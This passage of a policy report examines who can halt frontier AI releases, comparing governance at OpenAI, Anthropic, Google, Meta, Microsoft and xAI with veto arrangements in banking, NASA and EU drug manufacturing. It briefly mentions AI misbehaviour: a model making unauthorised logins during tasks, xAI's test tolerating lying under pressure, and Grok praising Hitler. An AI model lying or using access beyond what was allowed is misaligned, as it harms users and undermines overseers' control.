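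The fines may matter less than the court orders the state is seeking. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for instance by counting each misleading public statement separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged conduct and is seeking an injunction that would force it to change how it tests. A judge's order to stop an unsafe test would bind OpenAI whether or not the committee agreed.

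Near the start of the complaint, Bonta quotes a warning about a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The passage matches a sentence in Christiano's statement on joining the board word for word, so the state appears to be quoting a member of the committee against the company he oversees.

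## Who can stop a release at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to two attorneys general. No board committee at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI appears to have a similar power in published documents. At all five companies, executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and directors who disagreed would usually have to overrule or replace them.

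Anthropic has published far more about its oversight arrangements than the other four companies. It is also the only one with a separate trust that helps choose its board.

### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised at least eight times. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company must have a Responsible Scaling Officer, its name for an AI risk officer. The officer's duties are to:

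- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- interpret the policy in doubtful cases;
- propose changes to it.

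Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models. Specialists draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They don't have to send the board and the trust their decision, the report or the internal criticism until afterwards. Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, they had to share a decision to proceed before acting on it.

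The officer has to approve deployment decisions, so a refusal should stop a release. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and Amodei, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. Amodei may be able to end a deadlock by replacing the officer.

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its seven co-founders, became its Responsible Scaling Officer. He understands the models better than almost any outsider could, but he would fail the Basel Committee's test for a bank's chief risk officer because he had another executive post and a founder's stake in the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly accounts for this by requiring that at least one director receive any staff complaint about the officer's own conduct.

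Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so individual launches get less scrutiny than the reports suggest. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For some powerful models that it uses only internally, the next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy them and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This is a useful check on past decisions, but it can't prevent a deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on a review process before internal deployment.

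### What Anthropic's board must approve

The policy requires the board's approval in two cases. One is a change to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the officer propose. The board must consult the trust about the change but does not need its agreement.

The other case arises when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that its models add little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, treats this as an additional safeguard for special cases. The rule does constrain Anthropic, which might want to use that argument for its riskiest models. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role", and executives write the report. It is also unclear whether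 the rule covers models released between reports.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which cites the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. If the two disagree, the committee has no majority. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee, so it presumably relies on the full board's authority.

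In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found Anthropic's prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does name the people who decide, but the company could change the policy without amending its certificate of incorporation.

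### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit when the two conflict. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders created a trust because this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Its power rests on a special class of shares, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes.

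The trustees include Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them in October 2026, and that the trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. Advice is the weakest of the five degrees of authority described earlier, but the trust also has a stronger power over seats on the board.

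Accounts differ on how many Anthropic board seats the trust controls. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics' account is probably right, since the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

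The number of board seats the trust controls could decide whether it can stop a launch. If it controls four seats outright, it can replace all four directors with people who will order Dario Amodei to wait. If it controls three, it also needs the seventh director's vote, and it can't replace that director without the nominating committee's consent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, and Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee.

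Even with four seats, the trust would usually have to act through its directors. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The policy lets it refuse approval only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. To block any other release, it would need the votes of its directors, who owe their legal duties to the company and its mission and can't simply take orders from the trustees. Directors chosen by the trust have been a majority of the board since Narasimhan joined in April 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. No public dispute has tested them yet.

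A single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them. In 2023, Anthropic similarly let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Blocking a release could therefore put the trust itself at risk if the decision were very unpopular inside the company.

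The trust will become more powerful once enough founders leave and their special share lapses. But its supporters say they want it for the years when AI becomes dangerous, and the founders could easily still be in charge then.

In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). Trustees without a technical background can use this power to get an expert opinion that Anthropic's managers did not commission. Under the standard procedure, though, the reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company does not have to wait for them before deploying a model.

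### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post from that year, says the company's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrow its safety procedures. The October 2024 edition of the policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

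Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required the company to hold back models without adequate safeguards by default, but allowed exceptions that the company had to justify. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it could use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It could also relax its requirements if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent protections.

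Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that default with commitments that depend on competitors, and the July edition keeps them. Two of these commitments can require Anthropic to wait, but they cover only "highly capable" models. Models count as highly capable if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress in the field.

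| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Protections at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
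| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor has such a model and weak protections | Nothing specific | No |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay for the situation in the last row, which is the one it says it is worried about. It is also not obliged to wait if it cannot tell how good a rival's safeguards are, because that obligation requires strong evidence. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon does not trigger a delay on that ground alone, although Anthropic promises to maintain specific safeguards for such models.

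Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued with weak protections, those developers would determine the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

This argument has some merit. A company that would break an unconditional promise under pressure does little good by making one, and a pause by one developer doesn't remove its rivals' models from the market. But Anthropic abandoned the promise before anyone could see whether it would have kept it. The argument also relies on a judgement about competitors by people who gain from going ahead. A rival can reason the same way about Anthropic, in which case neither would stop.

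In objections listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the campaigner Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also objected to a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, which he says has no binding provisions on internal use. Regulators are more likely to enforce this second framework than a voluntary policy.

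Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including the delayed release of its Mythos model, strict filtering of questions about biology, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that he sometimes accepts commercial losses for safety. But Calvin's complaint was about what Anthropic would be obliged to do if its leaders no longer wanted to accept such losses.

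Version 3.1, published in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic did so in November.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay to its next generation of models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* instead says that the company postponed pre-training, the first long computation in producing a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

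Delaying training and delaying a release are different decisions. HuffPost Greece's more detailed account says Anthropic wanted to protect model weights and improve its alignment standards before training started, so a training delay seems more likely, though Anthropic may have done both.

Amodei called the decision precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. He said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January. The company also moved dozens of staff from building models to security, monitoring and safeguards. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 8% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not object to the delay.

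The pause shows that a stop is possible at a company with public shareholders, but it is little evidence of who could impose one. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, and it is not public whether the board's safety committee, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. If Amodei made the decision himself, he can also end the pause.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic had activated part of the Responsible Scaling Policy by 19 November. If that was the part for highly capable models, the two commitments that can require a delay might now apply, but the summary doesn't give enough detail to establish that.

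### Google

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assesses its models under the Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 edition, a model that reached one of these levels could go on general release only after a governance body accepted its safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

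This is a release gate, and a fairly strong one as written, because the model stays blocked until somebody approves it. Its weakness is that managers give the approval. The February 2025 edition names three possible bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, leads the first. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the second. The framework does not provide a way for a council that refuses a model to take the matter to Alphabet's board, so Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could presumably overrule it.

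The power to stop a release also depends on what counts as one. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model, and it published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. An approval requirement that applies only to "general availability" might not have stopped that launch.

The audit and compliance committee of Alphabet's board has traditionally overseen the company's major risks. In 2024 shareholders voted on a proposal to add the oversight of AI to that committee's charter. The directors opposed it, and it failed. Shareholder proposals at Alphabet almost always fail because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. A year later Alphabet settled a derivative suit about antitrust law by agreeing to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.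 Because the suit was about antitrust, the new committee's work may have little to do with dangerous models.

The clearest stop on record came after launch, in February 2024, when Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people because it was producing historically inaccurate images. Google has not disclosed any case in which one of its councils blocked the release of a frontier model.

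### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, contains a firmer rule than Anthropic's current policy. If Meta judges a model's risk "high", meaning it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta will not release the model until safeguards reduce the risk. If the risk is "critical", Meta will stop development. But a risk is critical only if the model would uniquely enable such an attack, so Meta could decide that a dangerous model isn't critical because an attacker could find similar help elsewhere.

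At Meta, a team of senior managers decides whether to release a model. After specialists assess the remaining risk, the team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The board's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees the development of AI, but Meta's framework doesn't give it a vote on releases.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of its votes. Directors could order him to hold a model back, but he could replace them at the next election, or sooner by written consent if the company's rules allow it. Meta's directors are therefore in a much weaker position than Anthropic's, some of whom were appointed by the trust.

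In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as cautious. It isn't known whether the managers who review models recommended the delay, or whether Meta could have launched over their objections. As at Anthropic, the chief executive disclosed a stop that he probably could have prevented.

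### Microsoft

Microsoft trains its own models but, unusually, many of the models in its products come from other companies, especially OpenAI. When it decides whether to offer one of those, it is partly reviewing the supplier's judgement.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model whose risk is high. Its Office of Responsible AI writes internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. The board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI alongside subjects such as climate and public policy, but has no published power to approve a model. Satya Nadella is both chief executive and chair of the board.

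In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply a California police force with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras, because it might misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often. This is Microsoft's one well-known refusal, and it was a judgment about whether a particular customer's use was acceptable. Nothing comparable is public for a frontier model.

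Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before either company deployed them. Altman misdescribed the joint board's approvals to OpenAI's directors in 2022, and Microsoft bypassed it when testing GPT-4 in India. In 2024 Microsoft first disputed reports of the Indian test and then confirmed them.

The episode shows a weakness of any shared approval process. Each company could reach customers without the other's help, and neither appears to have had an effective way to stop the other once it went ahead.

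### xAI

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought it in February 2026. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status the following year. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so the Delaware cases described earlier would not directly govern a suit against its directors. Musk runs SpaceX and controls it.

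xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, having missed its own deadline in May. It has numerical limits. One requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure, which is an undemanding standard for a system that people rely on. The framework assigns each risk to a member of staff and allows xAI to shut a system down temporarily if keeping it running would materially increase the chance of a catastrophe. However, it does not name a person or committee who could insist on a shutdown if Musk objected.

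xAI has restricted Grok several times after it caused harm. In July 2025 it suspended the chatbot's text replies on the social network X after Grok praised Hitler. In January 2026 it limited image editing after people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, by which time regulators in several countries had intervened. Neither was a decision to keep an unsafe system from the public in the first place.

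### How the five compare

A documented power appears in a company's published policy, charter or filing. A stated practice is something the company or its leaders have described doing, but that no published rule requires them to do again. Several of these frameworks are voluntary and more than a year old, so a documented power may not be enforceable or current.

| Company | Documented power | Stated practice | No public information |
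|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; board and trust approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk; trust elects directors | Delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026 | Who wins if the two decision-makers disagree; who ordered the delay |
| Google | A governance body must accept the safety case before general release of a model at a critical level | Removal of a feature in 2024 | Whether any council has refused a frontier model; who can overrule a refusal |
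| Meta | Senior managers approve; no release at high risk until safeguards reduce it | Delay of Muse in 2026 | Who ordered the delay; whether a board committee can block a model |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide | Refusal of a police contract, disclosed in 2019 | Whether anyone has stopped a frontier model |
| xAI | Company may shut down a dangerous system | Restrictions on Grok after harm in 2025 and 2026 | Which board committee covers AI risk; who could overrule Musk |

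### The committee promised at the White House

Under the White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each promised to have an independent board committee oversee their safety controls. Microsoft made no such promise, because Nadella did not sign the accord.

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, neither of whom is an Anthropic executive. The company disclosed the committee in a filing about four weeks after the signing, before any public explanation of how it means to carry out the accord, so it may have planned the committee regardless of the accord.

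It is unclear whether the other three signatories have designated their committees. Meta could use its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, which already covers AI development, and Alphabet could use its audit committee or its new risk and compliance committee. Musk would have to decide whether the promise he made for xAI applies to SpaceX's board, since the members of a committee drawn from xAI's own directors might all answer to SpaceX, its parent company.

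Any of them could keep the promise while leaving the final decision on every launch with the chief executive.

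## What makes a veto hold or fail: evidence from banks, medicines and spaceflight

No AI developer has described a case in which its AI risk officer blocked a launch that the chief executive wanted. Some of the delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta may have happened that way, but outsiders can't tell. For decades, banks, drug makers and NASA have given people the power to veto decisions, and some of those vetoes failed so badly that governments held inquiries. Their records suggest that a veto holds when the person using it can refuse without losing their job, knows enough to see the danger, and has reason to stop risky launches but not safe ones.

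### Independence: bank risk officers in the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, bankers could earn large bonuses from bets that usually made a little money but occasionally lost a great deal. Risk officers who reported to those bankers had to restrain the people who controlled their careers. In 2004 Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned its directors that it was growing too fast. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him for it and that a sales manager with no experience in risk had replaced him. HBOS disputed this, citing an inquiry by its auditor, KPMG, that had rejected his claims. By the time he testified, the bank had nearly collapsed and needed a government rescue.

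Comparing many banks gives better evidence than one disputed dismissal. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. The score combined six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

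They compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5% to 13% lower the following year, which would reduce that average fall to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that had scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the two economists allowed more fully for the size of the largest banks.

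A cautious bank might both avoid risk and hire a strong risk officer, in which case the officer may add nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that did worst when Russia's financial crisis spread in 1998 did not strengthen their risk controls more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risk-taking and its controls. When they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays constant, stronger controls were still linked to lower risk. But a bank could lose its appetite for risk and promote its risk officer in the same year, and they concede that it is very difficult to separate the two explanations.

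*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. Of the 372 US banks in the data, only 85 disclosed enough about their risk officers. In 2006, the risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of those 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. Shares in the 85 banks lost about a quarter of their value on average in the eighteen months from July 2007. After adjusting for other differences, banks whose officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse.

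These differences are very large, but they come from only thirteen banks, and one or two unusual ones could account for much of the result. Aebi and colleagues also had no valid statistical instrument for testing whether the reporting line caused the difference. They had no separate category for officers who reported to both the board and the chief executive, as the Federal Reserve now requires, so the study supports a direct line to the board but can't show that a second line to the chief executive does harm.

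Aebi and colleagues also found that giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no measurable difference across the 372 banks. They estimate that banks with a risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met more than six times a year, and the average was about four. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks towards risks that shareholders liked at the time. An AI developer's independent directors could do the same, because a director who is independent of the chief executive may still want the share price to rise.

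### When the law required a risk committee

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger US bank holding companies to set up board risk committees. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks forced to adopt a committee did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. The paper cites an earlier test of the mandate, which also found that it did not reduce risk.

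Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees and came away thinking that the committees actively monitored managers, although tasks required by regulators took up much of their time. This suggests that the forced committees were not just for show. Perhaps the banks that were forced to add committees had not needed them. A bank that mostly lends to local businesses can follow its risks in the ordinary accounts, so an extra committee has little to find. A frontier developer is more like a bank with a big trading business, whose risks don't show up in the accounts, so a committee has more to do there.

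Some newer evidence is positive. *Risk governance* found that explicit board limits on risk were strongly associated with better performance and lower tail risk at US bank holding companies. This finding is also correlational, and well-run banks may be more likely to set limits.

Three US banks that failed in 2023 (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic) all had separate risk committees. *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) reports compliance writer Richard Cassin's theory that other directors probably deferred to the committee and stopped asking questions themselves. A simpler explanation for Silicon Valley Bank's failure is that it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and that managers changed its models' assumptions when the models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates.

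Risk officers may not be cautious people. Banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply after many banks appointed chief risk officers. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin et al., 2017) suggests that the officers helped cause this, because they came to the job aiming to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, and derivatives appeared to do that. An AI risk officer could similarly come to see the job as finding safeguards that allow every launch to go ahead.

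These studies measured status, reporting lines and committees, but none measured a veto. The best reading of their results is that an officer's standing with the board helps somewhat, provided the board wants to hear from the officer.

### Formal and real authority

An officer whom nobody can dismiss may still approve everything if all the evidence comes from the people who want to launch. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in 1997 by distinguishing formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision).

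In their model, a superior and a subordinate both study a set of projects, some of which would be disastrous, but only the superior has the right to choose between them. The superior learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who knows the best project chooses it. Otherwise, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, because the two broadly agree on what they want and a blind choice could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, without having any right to decide.

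Suppose an AI risk officer's own tests settle the question for 20% of launches, and the product team knows the answer 80% of the time. The officer's judgement then decides 20% of launches and the team's proposal decides 64%, although the officer signs them all. In the other 16%, neither knows the answer. In the model, those launches don't go ahead, but a company with a launch date may proceed anyway.

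Repeating every test would cost too much in computing power alone, but the officer could repeat a few without telling the team in advance which ones. The officer could also refuse any launch proposed without evidence. That rule changes the model's result, because it gives the team a reason to supply proof. When the people raising a concern have to supply the proof instead, the result can be a disaster like NASA's two shuttle losses.

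### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers discussed by telephone with Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, whether Challenger should launch the next morning. Forecasters expected freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch, when the leakage had been worst.

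Thiokol had something close to a veto at that point, because George Hardy, a senior NASA manager, said he was appalled by its recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes to confer. The engineers kept arguing for a delay, until a senior vice-president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

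The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who gave the final go-ahead never learned of the engineers' objection. Nobody had included NASA's safety staff in the call.

The engineers were right, but they presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both warm and cool weather, so the link to temperature looked weak. The Commission included the flights without damage and found that all four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol already had those figures and could quickly have put them on one chart.

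Lund later testified that he had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. In an ordinary launch review, Thiokol would have had to show that they were safe. An AI risk officer could lose a veto in the same way if, the night before a release, the officer had to show that the model was unsafe instead of the team having to show that it was safe. In the Thursday case from earlier in the report, three unauthorised logins in 40 tasks would not prove the model unsafe, but they would easily justify a delay if the team had to show that it was safe.

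### Columbia and the independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, an arrangement similar to the one the bank studies favour. But safety staff at the centres that ran the shuttle still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not pursue any of the requests. Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before asking for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to provide it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

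The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. It would control the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every waiver of them, determine which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted NASA's headquarters to fund it directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. The power to classify anomalies may have been the most important, because everyone had regarded foam strikes as routine, so managers had never had to overrule a warning about them.

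NASA set up the authority under its chief engineer in early 2005. When the shuttle flew again that July, a large piece of foam came off but missed the orbiter. NASA then stopped flights for almost a year. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, reorganised the authority so that engineering, safety and medical staff at NASA's centres exercised it, still separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

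In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared the next shuttle flight "no-go" because of the foam remaining on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July.

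Griffin overruled the two officials, but unlike the decision-makers in 1986, he knew exactly who objected and why, and he overruled them publicly under his own name. The officials cited a real safeguard as their reason for not resisting further, one that NASA had not had on Columbia's flight. The safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as Challenger's earlier flights didn't show that its O-rings were sound.

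### The Qualified Person: a veto that works as routine

A single employee can stop a company from selling a medicine in the EU, usually without anyone outside the factory hearing about it. The law requires each drug maker to have at least one Qualified Person, who must certify every batch before it goes on sale.

The factory quarantines each new batch, and the laboratory tests samples against limits that the medicines regulator approved when it authorised the product, such as how much active ingredient a tablet may contain. The Qualified Person reviews the results and the manufacturing records, including anything that went wrong, and then signs off the batch or refuses. If the limit is 95% of the stated dose and the tablets contain 94%, the batch stays in quarantine even if the sales department wants it urgently, and a chief executive who shipped it anyway would break the law.

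Several rules support a Qualified Person who refuses to sign off a batch of medicine. A Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a similar subject and at least two years' practical experience with an authorised manufacturer. Authorities can discipline or suspend Qualified Persons who neglect their duties, so signing off a bad batch puts their career at risk. The company must provide the facilities the work needs. If it replaces the Qualified Person unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately. The regulator also inspects the factory and can suspend its licence.

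A Qualified Person's certificate doesn't protect patients from an impurity that nobody tests for. In July 2018 European regulators recalled many versions of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because one supplier's ingredient contained a probable carcinogen. The supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Qualified Persons had signed off batches for years because nobody was testing for that impurity.

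Companies releasing AI models have few of the things that make this veto routine:

- Agreed tests. A regulator approves the limits for a medicine before the factory makes a batch for sale. An AI developer mostly writes its own tests and sets its own thresholds, and can change both.
- Personal licensing. Nobody has to qualify to become an AI risk officer, and no authority can bar one who signs carelessly.
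- A regulator behind the officer. If a developer dismisses its AI risk officer for refusing a launch, it generally has no licence to lose.
- Repetition. A Qualified Person may judge hundreds of similar batches a year, and refusing one costs the company one batch. An AI developer releases a few very different models, and each refusal may be the biggest event of its year.

The Qualified Person also has an easier question to answer. The regulator has already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, so the Qualified Person only checks that each batch matches the approved product. An AI risk officer has to answer both questions. A developer could separate them by having its board committee approve the limits and acceptable uses in advance, leaving the officer to decide whether a particular model complies. The board can do this without waiting for a law, and can also require the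 officer's signature before any release, but it can't create a licence or a regulator.

### Incentives: an invented launch

Even an independent, well-informed officer may refuse too often or too rarely, depending on what the officer stands to gain or lose. Suppose a launch would bring in $50 million and might cause $1 billion of harm, and everyone agrees on the chance of harm. The launch is worthwhile only if that chance is below 5%, the point at which the expected harm equals the $50 million gain.

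Suppose the company would bear only $300 million of the harm, in damages and lost customers, and people outside it would bear the rest. If launching earns the company $50 million, it gains on average as long as the chance of harm is below 50 ÷ 300, or 16.7%. The officer gets a bonus of $0.1 million if the model launches and loses $10 million in future earnings and reputation if it causes harm, so the officer prefers to block any launch with a chance of harm above 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1%.

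| Who decides | Gain from launch ($m) | Loss if harm occurs ($m) | Launches if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| The company | 50 | 300 | 16.7% |
| The officer | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

At a 10% chance of harm, the company expects to gain $20 million by launching, but the launch costs the world $50 million on balance, so the officer's veto is useful. At a 3% chance, the launch is worth $20 million to the world as a whole, but the officer still blocks it.

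Whether the veto does more good than harm depends on the mix of launches. Suppose a company is considering ten launches, six with a 0.5% chance of harm, three with 3% and one with 10%. Launching them all has an expected benefit of $280 million. If the officer has a veto that no one can override, only the first six launch and the expected benefit is $270 million, slightly worse than having no veto. But if the riskiest launch has a 15% chance of harm instead of 10%, the expected benefit of launching everything falls to $230 million, and the veto is clearly worth having.

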